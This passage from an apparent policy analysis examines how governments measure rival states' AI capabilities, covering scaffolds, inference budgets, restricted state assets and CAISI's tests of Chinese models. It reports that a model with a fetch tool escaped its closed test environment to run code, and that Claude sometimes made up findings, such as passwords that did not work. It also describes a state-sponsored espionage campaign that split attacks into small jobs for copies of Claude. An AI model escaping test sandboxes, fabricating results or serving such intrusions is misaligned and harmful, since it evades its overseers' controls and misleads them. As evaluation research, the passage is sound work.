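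The exam is also a poor guide to what a private archive could add. Its questions were chosen so that a quick internet search would not answer them. Anthropic also blocked websites known to discuss the exam, then had Opus 5 read the records of every run and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on such a site. Those rules are sensible for a benchmark, but a state that connects a model to its files wants the model to find answers that are already there.

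Even a short list of tools can let a model do more than the evaluator intended. In internal testing, Anthropic found that a model with an unrestricted fetching tool could use public web services to run its own code outside the closed test environment and make any web request. The company now limits the tool to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. Without such a limit, an evaluator trying to measure what a model can do with search alone might also be measuring what it can do by running code.

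In some of the older studies that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, the tool's job is easier to identify. Toolformer fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, the fine-tuned model beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train. The fine-tuning used about 0.1 percent of the compute of the smaller model's original training.

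In another of the surveyed studies, the model retrieved passages similar to the text it was predicting, which added less than 10 percent to inference compute. On one data set, retrieval helped as much as increasing training compute more than 43-fold, and on others it helped less. This variation is what one would expect if the gain depends on whether the store holds what the task needs, which an outsider doesn't know about a rival's archive.

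How well a model can use an archive also depends on the format of the documents. The OfficeQA benchmark tests models on questions about a large collection of old US Treasury bulletins, and a model has to find the right tables before it can calculate anything. On the harder part, Mythos 5 scored 67.1 percent when Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text. Fable 5, the version of that model with more safeguards, scored 57.9 percent in a test by the software company Databricks, which supplied them as images. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but Anthropic attributes much lower scores for all models to having to read the raw files. A ministry with decades of scanned reports could gain about as much from converting them properly as from using a newer model.

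### Assets that only a state holds

Goemans and colleagues attribute asset gain to special assets that a model's original developers or testers did not have. Their examples include classified data, such as undisclosed software flaws and secret decryption keys; government-held expertise in fields such as stealth technology and advanced propulsion; and specialised hardware, such as sensors and machines that a model could control. They also mention a government-only cyber range, which is a realistic network for practising cyberattacks and defence.

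Tools and data that only a state holds do the same jobs as ordinary tools. An archive of software flaws supplies knowledge, and a simulation program calibrated on secret measurements does computation. A cyber range or a laboratory checks answers, so a state that has one can use an inference budget that would be wasted elsewhere. Decryption keys are unusual because a key lets a state decrypt data with almost no help from a model.

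Asset gain is defined relative to whoever did the testing. If a state tests its own model on its own secret files, its testers see no asset gain, while a foreign evaluator with the same weights but not the files misses all of it. Goemans and colleagues note that asset gain causes trouble only with the few actors who hold such assets. That reassures a company worried about criminals, but it doesn't help a government assessing a rival state, because the rival is one of those few.

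Goemans and colleagues write that the gain from these assets is very hard to estimate because they are secret, and that even establishing a present-day baseline is difficult. As a sign that the gain could be large, they cite the survey by Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in training compute. The survey gives weak support for this, because neither of its two entries above 1,000 involves secret data.

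Davidson and colleagues describe one case in which researchers fine-tuned a model on cleaned scientific text and then had it vote among many answers, for a gain of more than 2,000 on two mathematical benchmarks. The cleaned data alone gave a gain of more than 67, and the voting took over 64 times as much inference, so a good part of the 2,000 comes from the inference budget. They also cover InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences. They put its gain above 3,900 at following instructions and found none on many other language benchmarks. Both cases involved changing the model's weights, whereas an archive can help a model whose weights stay fixed. Gains in the thousands show that the right data can matter enormously on a narrow task, but they don't estimate what any government's files would add.

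Governments are building such combinations anyway. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order that created the Genesis Mission. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes a "closed-loop AI platform" that joins the Department of Energy's supercomputers and datasets. In a closed loop, the results of one experiment feed into the choice of the next. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) also lists experimental facilities and names national security among the aims. Together, the datasets, supercomputers and facilities could supply knowledge, computation and checking.

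*Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the private companies contributing to the mission. If their contributions include models that are on public sale, a foreign government could test the same models through an API but would learn nothing about the data and laboratories the mission uses with them. According to Tech Policy Press, the order also calls for foundation models for particular scientific domains. If the department trains those models on its own data, what they learn from it will be stored in new weights that the public models don't share, so testing the public models won't reveal it.

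The programme is large, with 297 projects in its first-year cohort by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026) gives the programme's stated goal as doubling scientific productivity within a decade. Project counts and goals don't measure asset gain, which would require running the same model on the same tasks with and without the department's data. Much of the mission is also ordinary science, so it is better evidence that states can connect models to their assets than that they have gained a secret advantage by doing so.

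### What an evaluator could use instead

The most direct substitute for the rival's restricted tools and data is those of the evaluator's own state. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national security authorities on tests that include restricted assets, and a government evaluator could do this with its own agencies. It would run the rival's model with its own archive and facilities and measure how much they improve the model's performance. It would need the model's weights, because using an API would send its secret files to the rival's servers.

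Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that restricted assets are specific to their owners, so results from one set don't carry over easily to another. An evaluator could learn a little more by testing a model with a random tenth of its archive, then half, then all of it. If the last half adds almost nothing, a rival with a bigger archive of the same kind probably gains little more, though one with a different kind of archive might still gain a great deal.

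An evaluator that lacks an asset can also try to imitate its effect. If the asset is knowledge, the evaluator can run an open-book test. It picks tasks that its own experts have solved, lists every unpublished fact their solution needed, and puts those facts in the prompt. If the model still fails, it lacked more than those facts. If it succeeds, the evaluator knows which facts would be dangerous in the rival's hands and can ask its intelligence services whether the rival has them. The test doesn't account for an archive that contains a complete solution or suggests a route the experts never thought of.

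Checking is easier to imitate because the evaluator already knows the right answers to its test tasks. It can tell the model after every attempt whether it succeeded, as AISI did in half of its runs. With the same budget, no checker that gives only a pass-or-fail verdict can be more accurate. But real facilities often return more than a verdict. A model in BenchCAD can see where its part differs from the original, and a failed laboratory experiment may show what went wrong. An evaluator that wants a cautious estimate should therefore supply detailed feedback as well.

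Computation is the hardest of the three to fake. The evaluator can substitute its own simulation software or return stored results for cases it has already worked out. But it cannot reproduce the output of a program better than any it has, and a model that explores freely will soon submit a case with no stored result.

A different kind of test measures how well the model handles unfamiliar tools. Toolathlon offers more than 600 tools in 32 applications, and Fable 5.1 completed 77.8 percent of its 108 tasks on the first try. AutomationBench puts the model in a simulated company with 47 applications, where it has to search for the right functions, obey written policies and ignore planted distractions. Fable 5.1 completed 31.4 percent of these tasks, Opus 5 26.9 percent and Fable 5 about 17 percent, though Fable 5 failed some tasks because of its safeguards.

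The two tests give different impressions of the same models. Opus 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, are barely a point apart on Toolathlon. Faulty connections can also make a model look less capable than it is. On Toolathlon's public leaderboard, 11 of Claude Opus 4.8's 324 runs left no record of activity and were counted as failures. Those runs account for most of the 3.7-point gap between the leaderboard score and Anthropic's own.

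Both benchmarks use ordinary office software, much of which the models have probably read about in training. A state's private tools would be less familiar. An evaluator could approximate them by inventing tools, with new names and manuals, and recording how quickly the model learns to use them. If the model succeeds, the rival could probably connect its own tools without much trouble, but the evaluator still wouldn't know what those tools add. If the model fails, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rival can train its model on the tools it actually has. For Toolformer, such training took a thousandth of the original training compute.

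## Systems in use that went beyond earlier tests

People who build a system for use take the best model they can get and add whatever helps, rather than changing one thing at a time as experimenters do. This makes it hard to tell how much each addition contributed, but it is closer to what a rival state would do. Some of these systems performed much better than tests of the same or similar models had suggested.

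### From a failed benchmark to a flaw in SQLite

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that tested, among other things, whether models could find and exploit memory errors in small programs. No model did well. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on the buffer overflow tests, where the model has to write an input that overruns the memory set aside for it. CyberSecEval 2 concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence "in their present states".

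Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security research team, thought the test was unrealistically hard. It gave the model a whole source file and asked for only the final input, without letting it write out its reasoning or run the program. They built a scaffold called Naptime, which gave the model a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python scripts, allowed 16 steps per attempt and checked automatically whether the attack had worked. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose to 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten.

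Twenty attempts with Meta's original prompt had reached a score of only 0.20. Because all the successes were partial solutions, Glazunov and Brand expected that method to level off at about 0.50, half the score the same model reached with Naptime.

In a second set of tests, the model had to make a program crash. Some of the tasks had an unintended easy solution, so Glazunov and Brand removed it and ran those tasks again. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's corrected scores. The tests in both rows used the same software for detecting memory errors.

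| | One attempt | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Naptime | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Naptime and the extra attempts each added 0.06 to the score alone, but together they added 0.29. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, Naptime lowered the score for one attempt from 0.27 to 0.22 but raised the score for twenty attempts from 0.32 to 0.58. An evaluator who tried the two changes separately would probably have dismissed both. They probably work better together because a model with tools can follow a different idea in each attempt, while a model that must answer at once tends to repeat its guesses. Naptime also makes several model calls per attempt, so part of its gain comes from extra inference.

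Some of the gain came from adding one sentence to the prompt. The original buffer overflow prompt did not mention that the program had a vulnerability to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added this, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 with twenty attempts.

Project Zero and Google DeepMind then developed Naptime into a system called Big Sleep. The team collected recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database program, and asked the agent to look for related mistakes that nobody had fixed (Google Project Zero, 2024). Running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent found an exploitable memory error that SQLite's existing tests had missed. SQLite's developers fixed the error the day they heard of it, before it reached an official release. The team believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable flaw of this type in widely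 used software. A few months earlier, Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored 0.01 on the buffer overflow tests with Meta's prompt.

The comparison is not exact, because people picked the starting points and each one came with a description of a recent change, which narrowed the search. The team also thought that a fuzzer (a program that feeds varied inputs to software until something breaks) would do at least as well if it were built for the target, although an ordinary fuzzer did not find this flaw in 150 hours of processor time. So in 2024 Big Sleep probably gave an attacker little that other methods could not, but it did more than readers of the published benchmark had reason to expect from its underlying model.

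### An outsider's scaffold on ARC-AGI-2

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few coloured grids next to the grids they should turn into, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the benchmark, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 percent at $0.81 per task. Poetiq, a small company that had no part in building the model, put a scaffold around it and scored 54 percent at $31 per task, a result that ARC Prize verified.

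According to Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google's Gemini 3*, Poetiq did not retrain the model, and its scaffold has the model generate, criticise, refine and verify an answer. The puzzles suit this method because their example grids provide a partial check, since a proposed rule that fails to reproduce them must be wrong. Poetiq also reported a similar gain with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task, so the scaffold worked with more than one company's model.

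Poetiq spent 38 times as much per task as the plain model, but its scaffold must also have added something that longer reasoning did not. Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's mode for reasoning at much greater length, scored 45 percent at $77.16 per task, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), and Poetiq beat that score for less than half the money. Google had the weights, far more computing power and an obvious interest in a high score, yet it had not found the best way to use its own model on this task. A foreign evaluator, who knows the model less well, is unlikely to do better.

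In February 2026, a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, beat Poetiq's scaffolded result without a scaffold, scoring 88.1 percent on the benchmark's public tasks. Imbue (2026) raised that to 95.1 percent with its own scaffold, at $8.71 per task. The public tasks may be easier than the ones ARC Prize used to verify Poetiq's result, but a rise from 31 to 88 percent is too big for that to be the main reason. Some of the rise may come from training on similar puzzles. ARC Prize noticed that Deep Think used the benchmark's standard numbering of colours without having been told it, a strong sign that such puzzles were well represented in its training data.

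The gain from a scaffold fell from 23 points to 7, but rose from a third to 59 percent as a share of the tasks the model failed without it. The two gains came from different scaffolds on different sets of tasks, so the increase may mean little, but these results don't suggest that scaffolds had stopped mattering.

ARC Prize expects companies to move general versions of these loops "behind the API", so that a customer gets the refined answer without seeing the loop. An evaluator who tested such a product would measure the model and part of its scaffold together, without knowing where the model ended and the scaffold began. An evaluator who had only the weights would be missing that part of the scaffold and might get worse results than an ordinary customer.

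Public rankings also leave out the most expensive systems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. That limit is reasonable for a competition, but a state could easily spend far more.

### A state-sponsored group and Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had built its own framework around Claude Code, which divided each operation into small jobs for separate copies of Claude, tracked progress outside the model and carried results from one session to the next. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

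Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main transitions. In one of the company's examples, one to four hours of work by Claude required two to ten minutes of a person's time. People also had to check Claude's findings, because it often overstated them and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work.

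Goemans and colleagues cite the operation as an example of a complex scaffold benefiting from a better model. It is weaker evidence of a gap between earlier tests and use than Big Sleep or Poetiq, because Anthropic compares it with an earlier criminal operation, in which people did much more of the directing, rather than with a test score. The nearest test is AISI's simulated company network, where the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from about the same time, levelled off early even with a very large inference budget.

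Equally capable models can produce both results. The simulation had no person to step in at the difficult points, and it included only one network, while the group targeted about 30. If a system gets into one network in ten, an evaluator who tests it on a single network will usually see it fail, but a group that tries 30 will get into three on average. A state that wants access to any company in an industry can therefore benefit from a system with a low success rate in tests.

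The group's framework relied mostly on standard open-source tools, and Anthropic describes the group's custom work as integration rather than new capability. An evaluator with competent engineers could therefore build something comparable. The Chinese group's use of an American model is harder to account for. A rival can use other countries' models, so a government that tested only the rival's own could miss the best one available to the rival. Using a foreign service carries a risk, since Anthropic could see the activity and ban the accounts. A state that runs its own weights avoids that risk.

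### Research systems inside Google

By late 2026 the leading companies were running their strongest models in large multi-agent systems that outsiders could not use. In December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a 1984 prediction about number systems in which a number can factor into primes in more than one way. Each system has a class group, which measures how far it departs from unique factorisation. The proof shows that, for one infinite family of these systems, the part of the class group associated with the prime 5 has an average size of exactly 2. Mathematicians had settled the case of the prime 3 in 1971 but had not been able to show that the average for 5 was even finite.

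新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that two multi-agent scaffolds, Cogentic and Aletheia2, solved a number theory problem using an unreleased internal version of Gemini 4. They had one human collaborator, the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Cogentic also formalized the main theorems of both resulting papers in the proof-checking language Lean.

Mathematics benchmarks need problems with known answers, so no earlier test could have contained this task. Meyerson and colleagues wrote the solution to their million-move puzzle into the prompts, but nobody could have done that here. Pagano may have supplied important ideas, though, and people outside the project cannot easily tell how much the proof depended on them.

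A week earlier, Google had posted six other papers by Cogentic, totaling 274 pages. *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026) reports that the system started with only the problem statements and that no mathematician took part. One paper gives a faster method of finding approximate equilibria in two-player games, cutting the error from more than a third to a fifth. Another proves a better bound on the time needed to factor large numbers, but the method involves such a large constant that it will not speed up any real computation.

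Cogentic can produce new mathematics without guidance. Comparing the six papers with the Cohen–Lenstra proof does not show how much Pagano contributed, because the problems were different and the later work also used a second scaffold. To measure his contribution, Google would have to run the same system on the same problem without him.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is an outside organisation's study of how far AI has sped up the company's own research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team worked for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data, including the performance of unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

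Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The main measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

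*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the internal models settle whether the pace of progress has changed. The public models alone could still be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. However, adding the latest internal models moved the estimate only from about 1.7 to about 1.9, a small change compared with the width of the interval. The more persuasive evidence may be in the material that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and METR describes much of the redacted material as open to several interpretations.

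Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. Wildeford gives no source, and the number more plausibly describes a company's total use than its budget for a single task. Even a small fraction of that multiple would exceed the budgets in most published tests.

Faster AI progress makes tests of released models less informative, even if the developer keeps to the same release schedule. If a developer always releases a model six months after finishing it, and the pace of progress doubles, the public will be behind by what used to be a year of progress.

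Public statements also gave outsiders an incomplete picture. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement may well have been accurate, but it left readers with the impression of a comfortable margin.

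METR had Anthropic's consent, while inspectors inside a rival state's programme might have only nominal consent. Lorica points out that METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR's assessment is therefore about the speed of improvement and does not show what any internal system could do on a particular task.

### Dividing the credit

In most of these cases, several things changed between the earlier test and the system in use. Suppose the weights, the scaffold, the inference budget and the amount of human guidance all changed. Each can be old or new, so a complete comparison requires 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A typical success story covers only two, all old and all new. When the weights are unreleased, nobody outside the company can run the other 14.

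Even a complete comparison might not divide the credit neatly. In the GPT-4 Turbo results above, whichever is added first, Naptime or the extra attempts, gets credit for 0.06 and the other for 0.23. Most of the gain comes from combining the two, so any percentage for the scaffold's share depends on an arbitrary choice of order.

Human guidance is particularly easy to overlook. In the function C(M, S, T, A, B), the variable A covers expertise that only a few organizations have, but no variable covers an ordinary specialist who reads a draft and suggests another approach. The operators of the 2025 campaign needed to give guidance for only minutes at a time, but the operation might have stalled without it.

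Progress over longer periods is no easier to explain. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* reports that finalists in a competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency, detected 86 percent of the planted software flaws in the final round, up from 37 percent a year earlier. Irregular attributes the wider progress in the field to better reasoning, purpose-built tools and longer context windows, all of which arrived in the same period. METR had far better data on Anthropic's acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but its estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration is still tentative.

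The division matters because a foreign evaluator can build a better scaffold, pay for a larger budget or bring specialists into the test, but can't reproduce a gain that came from unreleased weights that way. Poetiq's case is unusually helpful because the model was on public sale and the company published its solver, so anyone could run the missing combinations.

### Failures and secrets

The published cases are a biased sample of what happens when people build on a model, because engineers announce scaffolds that set records and don't report those that bring no improvement. Goemans and colleagues argue that gains from scaffolds deserve more attention from regulators, but they accept that most systems built on frontier models do not meaningfully advance the frontier.

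Luck adds to the bias. If 200 teams used scaffolds that made no difference, on a benchmark where chance gave each team's score a standard deviation of 3 points, the best team would beat the bare model by about 8 points on average, and readers would hear about that team. Poetiq's gain of 23 points is too large to explain this way, especially as ARC Prize verified it on tasks that are not public. Luck could explain an unverified gain of 5 points.

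A similar problem affects searches for rare successes. Google Project Zero describes in detail the run that found the SQLite flaw but doesn't say how many runs found nothing, so readers can't calculate the success rate per attempt. With the six Cogentic papers, it is likewise unclear how many problem statements the system tried.

This bias is less reassuring for a government than it may seem, because a rival can also try 200 scaffolds and keep only the best. The largest real gain therefore matters more to the rival than the typical one. That gain may be missing from the record because whoever found it kept it secret. Anthropic withheld evidence that might have helped its competitors, and an intelligence service that had found a much better way to use a model would have strong reason to say nothing.

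## How governments have tested foreign models

A government cannot test a system that a rival keeps secret, so published tests cover models that foreign companies have released. The most detailed reports on Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models and to assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems. CAISI's first report, in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

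The reports have a political audience. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the first one as clear evidence that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". But CAISI publishes enough about its methods for readers to work out which conclusions the scores support.

### Downloaded weights and a plain scaffold

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of a test set-up. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not use a Chinese API or a commercial host, noting that those might give different results, especially in tests of security and safeguards. Running its own copy also keeps CAISI's unpublished test tasks away from the developer.

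CAISI used the developer's recommended settings for context length, output randomness, system prompt and reasoning effort, which it set to the maximum. It ran a compressed version of the weights, with 8 bits per number instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to customers. To check that neither the compression nor a configuration error was harming the model's performance, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2026 (competition mathematics). For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reproduced only the GPQA-Diamond score.

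This is a good check on the weights and the inference software, but not on the scaffold, because both benchmarks consist of short-answer questions that need no agent. A model could match its developer's GPQA score exactly and still be running in a poorly suited scaffold.

For the tasks that needed an agent, CAISI used the ReAct agent included in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software. This agent runs a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, with no separate planner and no second copy of the model to review the work.

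CAISI accessed the American models through cloud APIs. Unlike an ordinary customer, it ran the capability tests on versions with the system-level safeguards switched off, so that filters would not block dangerous tasks. Refusals trained into the weights remained in every model. CAISI could have trained them out of the Chinese models but chose not to. This seems to have made little difference here, since GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved developing software exploits.

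### What a weighted token is

CAISI limits most agent tasks by weighted tokens. Much of what an agent reads is the same conversation sent again, which servers can usually process at a much lower cost than new text. The formula reflects this:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

Unique input counts each piece of text once, while total input counts it every time the model reads it. An input token therefore adds 0.25 the first time the model reads it and 0.02 each time after that.

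Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 1 million distinct tokens, but rereads them over many turns, so that it reads 20 million in total. The run counts as 200,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 830,000 weighted tokens. The UK institute, which counts every token a model reads or writes, would record 20.2 million tokens for the same run.

The two units have no fixed conversion rate. If the agent in the example reads 28.5 million tokens in total instead of 20 million, it uses exactly 1 million weighted tokens, or 28.7 million by the British count. An agent that writes 600,000 tokens, with the same unique input and 8.5 million tokens of total input, also uses 1 million weighted tokens, but only 9.1 million by the British count. The British counts differ because the first agent takes many short steps, while the second writes more at each step.

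CAISI allowed 1 million weighted tokens per task on two benchmarks and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. For an agent that takes many turns, the 1 million weighted tokens are probably more generous than the UK institute's limit of 2.5 million total tokens on its short cyber exercises, despite the smaller number. CAISI's budget is still small in dollar terms. At DeepSeek's prices for V4 Pro, the 830,000-token run would cost about $2.70, whereas Epoch AI spent hundreds of dollars on a single attempt at rebuilding a program.

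### Eight months behind, or two

CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months.

CAISI's method comes from school examinations. Item response theory estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the models are the students, and a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

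p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fits this formula to results from 35 models and converts ability to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.

The next table combines percentage scores from CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of difficult cybersecurity exercises. In PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, the model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language. The agent scaffold matters only for the first three rows.

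| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 39 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench | 44 | 42 | 60 | 78 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 75 | 79 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private tasks | 46 | not reported | 63 | 79 |
| FrontierScience | 74 | 75 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 |
| Three mathematics competitions | 96–97 | 96–99 | 92–95 | 96–100 |

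DeepSeek V4 Pro matches or beats Opus 4.6 on science and mathematics but trails it by 14 to 17 points on the cyber exercises, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Both estimates of the lag are therefore defensible for some set of tasks. CAISI's selection is more likely to be fair, because it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, while DeepSeek chose which scores to publish. CAISI's cyber score for DeepSeek is less reliable than the others, because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the exercises.

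An earlier CAISI report, from late 2025, found the same pattern. Kimi K2 Thinking, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 93.1 percent on a mathematics competition against 91.8 for GPT-5, but 40.0 against 73.5 on Cybench, a set of security exercises. Chinese models trail by as much on ARC-AGI-2 as on PortBench, and CAISI describes these two benchmarks as held out and uncontaminated. This suggests that public benchmarks resemble the Chinese models' training data and inflate their scores. The generic scaffold may also suit Chinese models less well, since they do worst where the model works as an agent, but this explanation is less likely and cannot be the whole one, because ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles.

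The scale can be used to estimate roughly how far better elicitation could move the lag. The American frontier rose by about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or some 58 points a month. A scaffold that doubled DeepSeek's odds on every task would add 120 points, worth about two months. It would raise the PortBench score from 44 to 61 percent and the cyber score from 32 to 48, larger gains than most controlled comparisons of working scaffolds have found. The lag would still be about six months, or longer if the same scaffold also helped American models. The lag is therefore a fairly reliable estimate of relative position, but a ministry that wanted to know what DeepSeek V4 Pro could do to its networks would care more about the 16-point gain in the cyber score.

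Months are a coarse unit for comparing models. GLM-5.2 scored within about 2 points of DeepSeek V4 Pro on each of the seven benchmarks outside cybersecurity that CAISI gave both models, yet CAISI matched DeepSeek with GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which is four months newer. GLM-5.2 did better on the cyber exercises. For the second assessment, CAISI also dropped ARC-AGI-2, where DeepSeek had done badly, and added a benchmark of exploit development. Some of the four-month difference may therefore come from the change in benchmarks.

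### Three lines of instructions

Z.ai publishes a short prompt for mathematics problems that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence in that answer. CAISI used this prompt and reports that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on the mathematics benchmarks without it. GLM-5.2 was level with the best American models when given the prompt, so an evaluator who omitted it could have concluded that the model was clearly worse at mathematics.

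CAISI knew about the prompt because Z.ai had published it alongside the weights. A state that kept its model secret would publish neither, and an evaluator who obtained the weights through espionage or defection would have to find details like the prompt by trial and error.

CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' and says the likely causes are differences in system prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. CAISI is a government laboratory with the weights, good hardware and the developer's settings, but it still gets less out of these models than others do. It has not published how much each of the three causes contributes. The shortfall matters little for the ranking if every model loses about the same amount, but it means that the scores understate what each model can do.

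Evaluators also have little time. According to CAISI (2026), Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, CAISI completed its assessment on July 8, and the results came out on July 17. When METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, it spent roughly one working day per model on elicitation, less than for some earlier models, and acknowledged that other scaffolds might elicit much more capability than its own.

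The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants faster results. It proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release, according to a Chinese translation of its study in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Three days is enough to run standard benchmarks and find obvious weaknesses in a model's safeguards, but it leaves almost no time to look for a better scaffold. Some single runs on long tasks take more than three days.

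### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights were public

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 through its own services in mid-July 2026 and promised the weights by July 27. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint assessment on July 23, so they cannot have downloaded public weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not state how they accessed the model. It says only that the "specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" led them to run a selective set of cyber tests.

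The most natural guess is that the institutes used Moonshot's API. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot had stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand exceeded its computing power, so the API's capacity was certainly limited. But the institutes do not give that as the reason, and they may have had another arrangement.

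Because of the limited access, the estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability has a wider margin of error than the estimates for all other models. It comes from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. Each task gives the model a known flaw in V8, the program that runs JavaScript inside the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a full exploit. The other models' estimates draw on more tasks from several areas of cybersecurity.

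Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The American models achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never achieved it. Scores from separate reports differ slightly, even for the same model. CAISI's own assessment two weeks earlier gave GLM-5.2 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, with a stated error of 0.9.

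The institutes also ran Kimi K3 ten times on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, with up to 100 million tokens per run. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one run. The two best models in earlier tests had done so in six and seven runs out of ten.

That single success shows that Kimi K3 can take over a small, weakly defended network on its own once someone has given it a foothold, although The Last Ones has no defenders and contains a deliberate way in. The average of 17 steps would not have revealed this, and the institutes would have had an even chance of missing it if they had made only five of the ten runs. The true success rate is still very uncertain after ten runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.3 to 45 percent.

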